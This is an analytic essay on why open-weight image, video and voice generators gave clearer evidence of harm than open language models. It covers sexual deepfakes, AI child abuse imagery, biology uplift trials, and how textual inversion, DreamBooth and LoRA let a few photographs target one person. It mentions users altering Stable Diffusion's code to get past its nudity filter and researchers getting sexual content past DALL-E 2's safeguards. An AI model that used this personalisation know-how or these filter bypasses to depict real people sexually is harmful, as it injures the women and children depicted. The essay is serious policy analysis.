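# Why image, video and voice generators became the clearest test of harm from open model release

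## Open weights, synthetic media and the claim to be tested

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, pictures, video or sound on request. Its developer builds it by running a very large collection of examples through a network of simple calculations and gradually adjusting the numbers in that network until the output resembles the examples. The adjusted numbers are the model's parameters, usually called its weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers use the model through a website. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it.

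Since 2022, developers have released capable image, voice and video generators with open weights. Artists and hobbyists started using them immediately, as did people who wanted sexual pictures of women they knew, sexual imagery of children, or a copy of somebody else's voice. People debating whether to publish the weights of powerful language models draw on this record because it lets them examine what happened after a release rather than guess.

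### What changes when the weights are public

A set of weights is expensive to make but easy to move around. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the company's image generator, which turns a written description into a picture, as "a single file that compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". Running it took 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, about what a decent gaming computer had.

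A base model is a general model as its developer releases it. Training one can cost millions of dollars. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing bill for Meta's Llama 2 language models at around $6 million. Altering a base model afterwards costs far less. In fine-tuning, a user continues the training on a small, chosen set of data. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores the changes in a small separate file. Both methods produce a derivative model.

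Kapoor and colleagues call a model open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code secret or attaches a licence that forbids certain uses. A developer that releases the weights gives up control over the model. The operator of a closed service, which users reach only through its website, app or programming interface, can read requests, refuse them, close accounts or quickly replace the model, though it may not do these things well. Once the weights are released, people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how they use it. A site that hosts the file can stop offering it, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and share them.

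Many people want open weights because of these same properties. A hospital can run a model on patient records without sending them to another company, and researchers can study its internal workings. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that people still need the hardware and skill to run a downloaded model, which will matter in determining who did the harm.

Two kinds of sexual imagery dominate the record. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. This includes leaked private photographs, but the argument about open release concerns generated images. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts a minor, and "AI CSAM" is CSAM generated or altered with AI.

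In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) argue on practical grounds for separating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of adults. Consent is irrelevant to CSAM because US federal law bans any sexually explicit depiction of a minor, so police can build databases of known images and software can search for matches. But an image of an adult doesn't show whether she consented to it. Ding and Suresh also reject the idea that an obvious fake is harmless, since victims of plainly artificial images still suffer harm to their health and reputation, and some withdraw from life online. By contrast, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, treat AI CSAM as part of AI-generated NCII, so two figures for "NCII" may not cover the same images.

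### From face-swapping to open video models

Long before generative AI, anyone good with Photoshop could make fake sexual pictures, but the work was slow. The automated version arrived late in 2017. Anderson, an engineer at Stanford University, says a Reddit forum for "deepfakes" opened on 2 November that year. Its members posted videos in which software had mapped a famous actress's face onto a performer in existing footage. *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here* (Cole, 2017), published that December in the technology magazine Motherboard, brought the videos to wide notice. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018), enthusiasts had built a user-friendly application for making them. VICE also complained that the press had focused on possible political hoaxes while the people being harmed were women. Even with synthetic media, then, commentators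 first paid more attention to a predicted harm than to one already happening.

The targets soon widened. Within a year or two of the first videos, easily accessible apps could "strip" the clothes off any woman in a photograph (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Kapoor and colleagues report that one automated account on the messaging service Telegram produced more than 100,000 such images. Much of the underlying software was open, and Ding and Suresh count nearly 200 "nudifying" programs built on it. But these tools could only swap a face or alter an existing photograph, and they often did it badly. Kamachee and colleagues judge that poor realism, inefficiency or the skill required held such methods back before 2022.

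DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in April 2022, could turn a one-sentence description of almost anything into a fairly photorealistic picture. OpenAI ran it as a closed service. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* explains that the company removed the most explicit images from the training data, blocked requests that broke its rules, and tried to prevent realistic depictions of real people's faces. OpenAI also admitted users gradually. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (May 2022) reports that early users had made over 3 million images and that the company would admit up to 1,000 more people a week. Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but they know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of chosen individuals on any scale.

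Stable Diffusion followed on 22 August 2022, with both its code and its weights public, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that, unlike with DALL-E, "they released the whole thing". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that Stability AI had planned a more gradual release, starting with a hosted service, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days into that stage. The official release came with a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and with a safety filter, a separate program that checked the images and that users could adjust.

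Sexual misuse began before the official release. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, users of the message board 4chan used the leaked model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. A TechCrunch article from 24 August, two days after the release, described several 4chan threads of such pictures (quoted in Mind Matters, 2022).

DALL-E 2, which was closed, and Stable Diffusion, which was open, came out four months apart, but comparing them does not isolate the effect of open release because their training data also differed. OpenAI had filtered explicit material out of its training data, whereas Stable Diffusion was trained on a scrape of the web that, according to Kamachee and colleagues, contained a substantial amount of sexual content and some CSAM. An open model trained on DALL-E 2's data might have had a different history.

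Video followed the same pattern about two years later. OpenAI presented Sora, a closed video generator, in February 2024, and other companies responded with models that anyone could download. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes a model of more than 13 billion parameters, released in December with the stated aim of closing the gap between closed and open systems. Alibaba's *Wan* (2025) introduced a 14-billion-parameter model and a smaller one that needs 8.19 gigabytes of graphics memory, only a little more than Stable Diffusion had needed for still images. By November, Tencent had an 8.3-billion-parameter successor for consumer graphics cards (*HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report*, 2025). *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (2026) compared video generators in January 2026, when at least eight open ones were available. Kamachee and colleagues find that a handful of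 open models, including Wan and HunyuanVideo, account for most of the sexual AI video online that they could trace to a model.

### The argument about text

Open release of language models had already become controversial in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version. The model, small by today's standards, was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The post also says that the public will need to be more sceptical of text online, just as deepfakes call for more scepticism about images. The digital-rights group EFF objected that hinting at dangers without substantiating them was itself risky.

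OpenAI chose what it called a staged release for GPT-2. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, and used the intervals to look for misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that they sorted possible abusers by skill, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups, and watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little grasp of the technology, and the talk had faded by May. They concluded that threats from the less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

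When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by fine-tuning the model to write propaganda for four extremist positions. This combination of a demonstration by researchers and no known real-world case would recur.

It is unclear how much nine quiet months prove. Solaiman and colleagues say that monitoring forums could not reveal what a government or a competent criminal gang was doing in private. They also thought the calm might end once somebody built an easy-to-use interface, with the deepfake app of 2018 in mind as a precedent.

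The argument returned in 2023, when models were much stronger and the possible harms greater. In March, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers under a non-commercial licence, but the files soon leaked to the public. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the company's release strategy. Kapoor and colleagues cite six papers and articles from that year on the danger that language models might help someone make a biological weapon, along with continuing warnings about disinformation and scams. They also cite two studies from January 2024 in which a language model gave people no significant advantage over an internet search in finding the information needed for such an attack.

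### The claim

The two histories suggest a contrast that Kapoor and colleagues come close to stating. They examined one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found six of the seven too incomplete to show that open models had made anything worse. But when they analysed NCII themselves, they wrote of "clear, demonstrated harm". The general claim to be tested is that the harms from open media generators were immediate, visible and took little skill to cause, while those from open text models were largely speculative. The media harms could have any one of those three qualities without the others.

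The immediacy of harm can be measured as the time between a model's release for download and the first documented abuse made with it. For Stable Diffusion, that seems to have been days. But sexual deepfakes were almost five years old by then, so a short interval may mean either that the release created a new harm or that people already doing harm had started using a better tool.

How visible the harm is depends on what an outsider can learn from the output alone. Someone who finds a sexual image of a real woman can see the harm in the image itself, though they may not be able to tell which model made it, or whether a model made it at all. A text model's answer to a question about a virus shows much less, because any harm depends on what the reader did with it.

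The claim about skill is the most likely to be only partly right. Kamachee and colleagues call creating NCII with these models "low-effort", but they also write that Stable Diffusion was not especially accessible on its own, and that early misuse centred on celebrities. Widespread abuse of private individuals came after other people built simpler tools around it. "Low-skill" might therefore be a good description of the finished apps but a rather poor one of the weights alone.

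"Speculative" here describes a danger supported by forecasts and tests, with few or no documented cases. Such a danger can still be real, and a lack of cases may mean only that they are hard to find. The description also dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues published their paper, and language models have become far more capable since.

Even if the claim holds on every count, it would not show that open release was to blame. Face-swapping tools already existed, and closed services sometimes produce what their operators forbid, so the first question is the marginal risk of open weights, meaning how much harm they added to what people could do anyway. The second is irreversibility, or whether a developer, hosting site or court can do anything after release to reduce the harm when copies cannot be recalled. The third is whether safeguards still work once users modify the model.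 After reports of celebrity nudes, Stability AI changed its software so that its filter returned a blurred image when it detected nudity, but Fortune (2023) noted that users could still alter the program to get what they wanted because the company had given them the code. If users can get around every safeguard this way, a developer's precautions protect only against people who don't modify the model.

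## Harm in the output and harm through information

To make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) with an image generator, a person needs a photograph of someone and a working tool. Posting the picture or sending it to people who know the victim harms her without any further step. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, report that victims of such images describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own likeness.

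If the maker keeps the picture to himself and the woman in it never finds out, it is less clear that he has injured her, although he has used her likeness without asking. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) puts child abuse imagery in its own category because societies tend to see the act of generating it as harmful. It is also the only kind of generated likeness that some jurisdictions criminalise even when it is stored and viewed privately. The harm therefore either lies in the image itself or requires only that someone share it.

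A language model's contribution to a weapon comes much earlier. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Amazon researchers, breaks a chemical or biological attack into stages. The attacker chooses an agent and a target, acquires materials and equipment, recruits people, produces the agent, puts it into a form a device can deliver, and releases it, while staying alive and avoiding the police. A model could give advice at any of these stages, but the advice hurts nobody until someone buys the materials, does the laboratory work and carries out the attack.

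### Multiplying the steps

If an attempt succeeds only when every step succeeds, its chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that someone completes the first step, and each later p is the chance that they complete the corresponding step once they have completed all the earlier ones.

A hypothetical weapon project has five steps: information, materials, practical skill, production and use. Using illustrative numbers that don't estimate any real danger, say the attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding the right information in existing sources and a 0.3 chance of succeeding at each of the other four steps. The chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00729. A model that supplied perfect information would raise the first number to 1 and the total to 0.0081. That increase of about 11% is the most any model could add through information alone,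 because the attacker already had a 0.9 chance of finding it.

For the fake sexual picture, the photograph is on a public profile and sharing takes a few seconds, so obtaining the photograph and sharing the fake each have a chance of success close to 1. The only obstacle is the skill needed to make a convincing fake. If an untrained person had a 0.02 chance of making one in Photoshop and a 0.9 chance with an image generator, the generator would make success 45 times as likely.

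The 45-fold increase comes from how low the skill step was before the tool arrived, not from the chain being short. In the five-step weapon project, raising practical skill from 0.02 to 0.9 would also multiply the chance of success by 45, from about 0.0005 to 0.022. A longer chain lowers the overall chance of success but doesn't limit how many times it can multiply. The reassuring result for text therefore depends on two assumptions, that a language model helps only with information and that the information was easy to find anyway. If a model helped its user through the whole project and raised each of the four harder steps from 0.3 to 0.45, the overall chance of success would rise about fivefold.

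A small gain in probability can also be serious. The increase from 0.00729 to 0.0081 is about one more success per 1,200 attempts, and Gupta and colleagues consider only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. The formula leaves out how many people would try and how much damage a success would do.

People who use this formula often fill it with average success rates for each step. That works only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But someone who is patient and careful at one laboratory task will probably do well at another, so the chance that a single person completes every step is higher than the averages suggest. Dependence can also lower that chance, for example if buying the materials alerts the police and makes every later step harder. An attacker who gets stuck may also recruit help or switch to an easier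 plan, which changes the chain of steps.

### A trial with real laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the practical-skill step directly. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that model the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet alone. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't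 know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for the separate tasks in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

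| Task | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. They estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate reduction and well over a doubling. The group with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

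Multiplying average success rates can give a poor estimate of how many people complete every task. For the three core tasks, this method predicts that about 2.0% of the group with models and 1.2% of the group without would complete all three, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but allowing for that rule raises the predictions only to about 2.9% and 2.2%. Only nine people completed all three tasks, so luck may explain part of the remaining gap. A gap would also be expected if the same few able and persistent people succeeded at task after task.

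The trial doesn't rule out that language models help novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out whole stages of weapon development. Participants had an equipped laboratory with the materials on hand, worked on separate tasks rather than one continuous project, and did simplified versions of some tasks.

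To explain why people failed, Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration, such as a video, may convey hands-on knowledge better than an exchange of text with a model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. For the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked, and up to 41% of them succeeded.

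That finding undermines the 0.9 in the illustrative chain. Of the 60 people who requested any materials for the task, fewer than half ended up with a workable plan, so better advice might have roughly doubled the number who succeeded. The gain might also have been smaller, because those who chose the right plan may have been more capable, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others could have failed at the lab work anyway. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models would do, although it remains the best evidence on novices doing physical work.

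Newer evidence comes mainly from computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task because a model helped. The uplift in this study was large, but it was measured only on answers and computer work.

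Gupta and colleagues had people with a little college-level science write attack plans, some with a language model and some with a search engine, and asked specialists to grade them. The specialists sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Nobody tried to carry out a plan. That step seems to be an obstacle for professional scientists too. Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

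In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, a co-author of the trial notes that it covered novices doing lab work and left open whether a model could help a team of experts design something new. The trial may also understate the danger, because users take months to learn what a model can do and to build tools around it. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, but says this schedule makes sense only if a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result. If the weights are open, people who already have them can ignore the new safeguards.

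### Mixed cases and the problem of recognition

Some generated audio and video causes harm only if people believe it. A scam that uses a cloned voice works only if a listener is convinced and sends money, and the harm from a faked video of a politician depends on viewers thinking it is real. Text can sometimes harm people directly. A language model can write threats or sexual abuse addressed to a named person, who is hurt by reading them, and this requires no materials or laboratory skills. A language model that carried out a cyberattack itself would also remove many of the human steps.

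Sexual extortion combines both kinds of harm. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe offenders who use a fabricated sexual image of a child to demand money or real images. Sometimes the offender only threatens to make one. The injury then comes from a written message, but the child has reason to believe the threat because image generators are easy to get. The length of the chain depends on how much someone still has to do, or believe, after the model has produced its output.

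Harmful images are also easier to recognize than harmful information. Almost any adult can tell that a picture is sexual, and someone who knows the woman in it can tell that it shows her. But a correct laboratory procedure may look the same in a student's notes and an attacker's, and a dangerous-looking one may be wrong and useless. Gupta and colleagues needed separate panels of technical and operational specialists to judge the attack plans in their study. The specialists scored each stage for such things as accuracy, completeness and the likelihood of being caught. Zhang and colleagues say that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate what language models produce.

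The person using the model has the same advantage with pictures, which is partly why making a convincing fake takes little skill. They see at once whether the image looks like the target and can try again if it doesn't. If, again for illustration, only one attempt in ten is convincing, the chance of at least one convincing image after 30 attempts is about 96%. A novice who gets bad laboratory advice may not discover the mistake until an experiment fails days later, and may not know which part of the advice to blame. In the biology trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question.

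### Whether wholly synthetic CSAM harms anyone

The idea that the image itself is the harm is easiest to apply when the image shows a real person, and harder to apply to CSAM that depicts a child who doesn't exist. In a 2018 philosophical paper, written before the current image generators, Moen and Sterri explored the arguments that producing and viewing such material may not be harmful in itself if no real child is involved, and that it might even prevent abuse by giving people with a sexual interest in children another outlet.

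Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply by listing seven kinds of harm. Their first and best-supported point is that much AI CSAM involves real children. Offenders alter photographs of children they know, or fine-tune a model on images of a past victim, who is then abused again in new pictures. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were also trained on CSAM showing real children, which came through LAION-5B, a public collection of image links. The argument about fictional children doesn't apply to an altered photograph of an actual child. An image of an invented child may be connected to a victim only through the training data, and there would be no such connection if the developer had removed all CSAM from that data.

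Several of the other harms don't require the depicted child to exist. Offenders can show synthetic images to a real child to make abuse seem normal. A market for such images rewards people for building better tools to make them. Investigators also have to work out whether a realistic image shows a child who needs rescuing, and time spent on an invented child is taken from real cases. This last argument seems the strongest against wholly synthetic material, at least when it is realistic, because it doesn't depend on any theory about how the images affect viewers.

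The psychological arguments are weaker. Ó Ciardha and colleagues worry that synthetic images will attract people previously deterred by conscience or fear of the law, and lead some users towards contact with children. They cite a 2022 survey by Insoll and colleagues in which CSAM users who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek such contact. But this is a correlation about CSAM in general, and people already inclined to offend may also view more of it. Some studies of whole populations found lower rates of sexual offending when pornography, including CSAM, was more widely available. These don't settle the matter either, because many other things changed in those countries at the same time. Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge that evidence directly linking harm-minimising beliefs to offending is "scant".

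If synthetic images lead to abuse in this way, the harm takes more steps: a person views them, his inhibitions weaken, he finds a child, and he acts. Nobody has good numbers for those steps, or for the possible protective effect, which also depends on what viewers do later. Ó Ciardha and colleagues leave room for research into carefully controlled material, distinct from AI CSAM and made without any representation of real children, that might help some people avoid offending. They put the burden of proof on those who call AI CSAM harmless. That seems right for the material now in circulation, because much of it involves real children and the rest takes up police time, even though the effect on viewers remains unknown.

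## How a few photographs are enough to target one person

When Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, users could get a picture of a film star by typing her name, but typing a neighbour's name produced a picture of a stranger. That month, researchers published two ways to teach such a model a new face or object from a handful of photographs, and later methods made this cheaper and easier.

### Why a name works for a celebrity

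Stable Diffusion makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Software converts the user's written prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers that guide each step. The model learned to follow these vectors by training on captioned pictures. If a name appeared often enough in captions for pictures of the same face, the vectors for that name guide the model towards that face.

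*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) examined how many training images of a person a model needs to produce a recognisable likeness. The researchers estimated how many training images showed each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, generated 1,000 pictures of each person, and used face-recognition software to compare these with real photographs. In two early versions of Stable Diffusion, the likeness improved sharply at about 364 training images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. In a later version, the figures were 527 and 369. Fifteen people also rated pictures of 40 of the celebrities, and their judgments of who was recognisable matched the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time.

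These are rough numbers for old models. A direct test would mean training a model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of the same person, at an estimated cost of $10 million, so Verma and colleagues compared different people within finished models. Their method treats every picture as equally useful, which isn't quite true. One woman with 706 training images was reproduced poorly, perhaps because only six of them showed her alone. Still, someone with a few dozen photographs online, most of them captioned without her name, would fall far below any of these thresholds.

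Describing her in words doesn't solve the problem. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) asked people to describe objects, such as a decorated teapot, in up to 30 words and well enough for an artist to recreate them. Pictures generated from these descriptions lost the finer details. A face would probably be harder still, since any short description fits many people.

### Teaching the model a new word

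Gal and colleagues' solution, textual inversion, leaves the model as it is and invents a word for it. Every word in the model's vocabulary has a vector, but there are many possible vectors that belong to no word. Given three to five photographs of something, a program searches for the vector that makes the model best at reconstructing them:

v* = arg min_v E‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, v)‖²

Here ε is noise that the program adds to a photograph, and z is the noisy result. The model's estimate of that noise at step t is ε_θ, given a caption containing the invented word, whose vector is v. The program searches for the v that gives the smallest average error in this estimate, keeping the model's weights, θ, fixed. Afterwards the user can put the new word into any sentence, like an ordinary word.

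Gal and colleagues had harmless uses in mind, such as turning a child's toy into a painting or letting an artist license a style. They also used the method to reduce bias. The model's pictures of a "doctor" varied little in sex and ethnicity, and a replacement word learned from a small, more diverse set of pictures gave more varied results.

Learning one word took about two hours on two professional graphics processors. Gal and colleagues recognised that personalisation could help people forge pictures of private individuals, but they wrote that their model did not "preserve identity to the extent where this is a concern". That judgement covered only their own method, and a stronger method appeared later that month.

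In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) captioned three to five photographs of a particular dog "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string of characters that means almost nothing to the model. They then adjusted the model's own weights until that caption produced images of that dog.

Training on so few pictures can spoil a model. It may start to draw every dog as this one, or keep repeating the poses in the photographs. To prevent this, Ruiz and colleagues had the unaltered model generate a supply of ordinary dogs beforehand, and trained on both sets at once. The quantity they minimised was:

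L = L_subject + λ L_class

The first term is the error on photographs of the particular dog, the second is the error on the ordinary dogs, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Adding the second term made the likenesses slightly less faithful, but the pictures were more varied and the model stayed much better at drawing other dogs.

DreamBooth took about five minutes on one high-end data-centre processor. When 72 people compared its results with those of textual inversion, they judged that DreamBooth reproduced the subject better in 68% of cases and worse in 22%, and were undecided in the rest. The 30 test subjects were all objects and pets, so the study did not test human likenesses.

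A handful of photographs is enough because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Ruiz and colleagues showed this by changing the class word in the caption. With the correct word, such as "dog" for a dog, the generated pictures scored 0.744 for similarity to the subject, close to the 0.774 that real photographs scored. The score fell to 0.454 with a wrong word and to 0.303 with no class word. In another example, the model was trained on four pictures of a cat's front and could still draw the cat from behind, filling in its back from what the model had already learned about cats.

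The same thing happens with people. The photographs supply a face, and the base model generates the rest based on the bodies in its training data, so someone can make a sexual picture of a woman without already having one. Kamachee and colleagues point out that social media posts, school yearbooks and family photographs were enough. Keeping a person out of the original training data doesn't protect her if a user can add her later, and a filter that blocks famous names won't catch a meaningless string used in place of her name.

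Using the method published in the DreamBooth paper required either a model's weights or an operator willing to do the training. Ruiz and colleagues tested it on Google's Imagen and on Stable Diffusion, but outsiders could repeat only the Stable Diffusion experiment on their own computers, because only that model's weights were public.

### Storing a face in a small file

DreamBooth alters the whole model, so each new subject requires saving another copy of several gigabytes. LoRA, the low-rank adaptation mentioned earlier, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft for language models (*LoRA*, 2021), and users of image generators later adopted it for DreamBooth-style training.

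Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Instead of changing a matrix W directly, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W' = W + BA

W is frozen, and training changes only B and A. Suppose W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 numbers. At rank 16, B has 768 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 768 columns. Each contains 12,288 numbers, so training adjusts 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824, about 4% as many.

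The product BA is a full 768 by 768 table, but it squeezes every input into 16 numbers before expanding it again, which limits how complicated the change can be. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model usually requires only a simple change, and their tests on language models supported this. The same seems plausible for a face, since a model that can already draw faces has only one more to learn.

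The saving grows with the size of the matrix, and users can leave many matrices unchanged. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base model, compared with 35,000 gigabytes for a hundred full copies. Training also needed less than a third of the memory, because the computer no longer had to store the extra data needed to update the frozen weights.

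A file this small is easy to share. The recipient adds BA to their own copy of the base model, and can later subtract it and add another. They don't need the photographs, the training hardware or an understanding of the method. One person with some skill can train a file once for thousands of people who could not have trained it themselves.

But a LoRA file is useless without the base model it was made for. People can exchange these files because they all have copies of the same few open models. With a closed service, they would have to persuade the operator to load the file.

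This division of labour is the main reason LoRA matters for abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. In *Harm without limits* (2026), it reports finding free LoRA files that offenders had trained on abuse images of a survivor who is now in her twenties. Anyone with such a file can make new images of her without ever having the originals.

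### What it costs to make one

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study of models that depict real people, is the usual source for figures on the time and resources needed. It reports that a LoRA of a particular person can take as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes to make. These figures are hobbyists' claims, and the researchers didn't generate any images with such models themselves, for ethical reasons. The number of images comes from model descriptions and guidance on Civitai, a site where users upload and download models, and the time and memory figures come from an online video tutorial.

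The figures are therefore closer to a best case than an average. Some of the most popular models used around 200 images. Hawkins and colleagues say that a consumer laptop is enough, but most laptops have far less than 24 gigabytes, which is about three and a half times what Stable Diffusion needed just to run. The Internet Watch Foundation gives almost the same numbers, 20 to 30 images and 15 minutes, but doesn't describe a test of its own, so it may be repeating the same guidance. Even if the true figures were several times higher, a determined hobbyist could still do the job in an evening.

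Textual inversion and DreamBooth used three to five photographs, mostly of subjects such as teapots and dogs. Hobbyists recommend more for faces, perhaps because people are very good at noticing when a face is slightly wrong. LoRA did not reduce the number of photographs, but it reduced the hardware and storage needed and, above all, made the results easier to share.

Many people use these methods for legitimate purposes. Hawkins and colleagues list architecture, animation, education and advertising among the uses of image generators, and much of this work requires a model that can draw the same building, character or product in more than one image. A man who trains a model on photographs of himself to make portraits runs the same program as one who trains it on photographs of a colleague. The software can't check whether the person in the photographs agreed, so a developer can't remove the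 harmful use without also removing legitimate ones.

### One photograph and no training

To avoid the two-hour search for a new vector each time, Gal and colleagues had suggested training a second network, called an encoder, to convert pictures directly into a form the generator can use. Developers later built such encoders for faces and other subjects. An identity adapter is an add-on of this kind for people. Its developer trains it once on a large collection of pictures, and it can then handle faces that were not in the collection.

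With an adapter, the developer does the training instead of the user. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey, describes FastComposer, which uses an image encoder to personalise pictures without fine-tuning, and UniPortrait, which can put one or several chosen people into a portrait. Early results weren't always as good as those with fine-tuning. The method in *DreamTuner* (2023) works from a single picture, but a few extra training steps still improved the likeness.

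Image-editing models are even easier to use. The user supplies a photograph and a written instruction, and the model returns an altered picture. People use them to replace a background, restore a damaged family photograph or show a sofa in another colour. Some closed services, including xAI's Grok, also offer editing, so this ability doesn't depend on open weights.

People could make a sexual fake from one photograph before these models existed. The nudifying apps of 2019 and 2020 did it, and Kamachee and colleagues describe how early users of diffusion models did it with inpainting, in which the model redraws one region of a picture. Inpainting keeps the rest of the photograph, so the pose and setting stay largely the same. A newer model can show the same person in a different pose and setting, which previously required a DreamBooth model or a LoRA.

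The Internet Watch Foundation reports that this has already changed what offenders do. Its analysts say offenders who used to need a LoRA to depict a particular child can now get convincing images from one reference picture with some newer models. The evidence is analysts' observations and remarks in offenders' forums, not a measured comparison, so it shows that the shift has begun but not how far it has gone.

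### From public figures to classmates

A base model alone could be used to target only people famous enough to have hundreds of pictures in its training data. DreamBooth extended this to anyone with a few photographs online, though its user still needed to be comfortable with research software and have access to an expensive processor. LoRA reduced the hardware needed and let other people reuse the result. Hawkins and colleagues found models of actors and musicians on Civitai, but also one, labelled "Celebrity", of somebody with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

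The youngest victims are often targeted by people they know. The IWF describes a 2023 case in Spain in which 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward and 11 boys were identified as having made or shared the pictures. In Romania, a secondary school student made fake nudes of 11 of his classmates. After sexual deepfakes spread through more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and other institutions in 2024, over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers.

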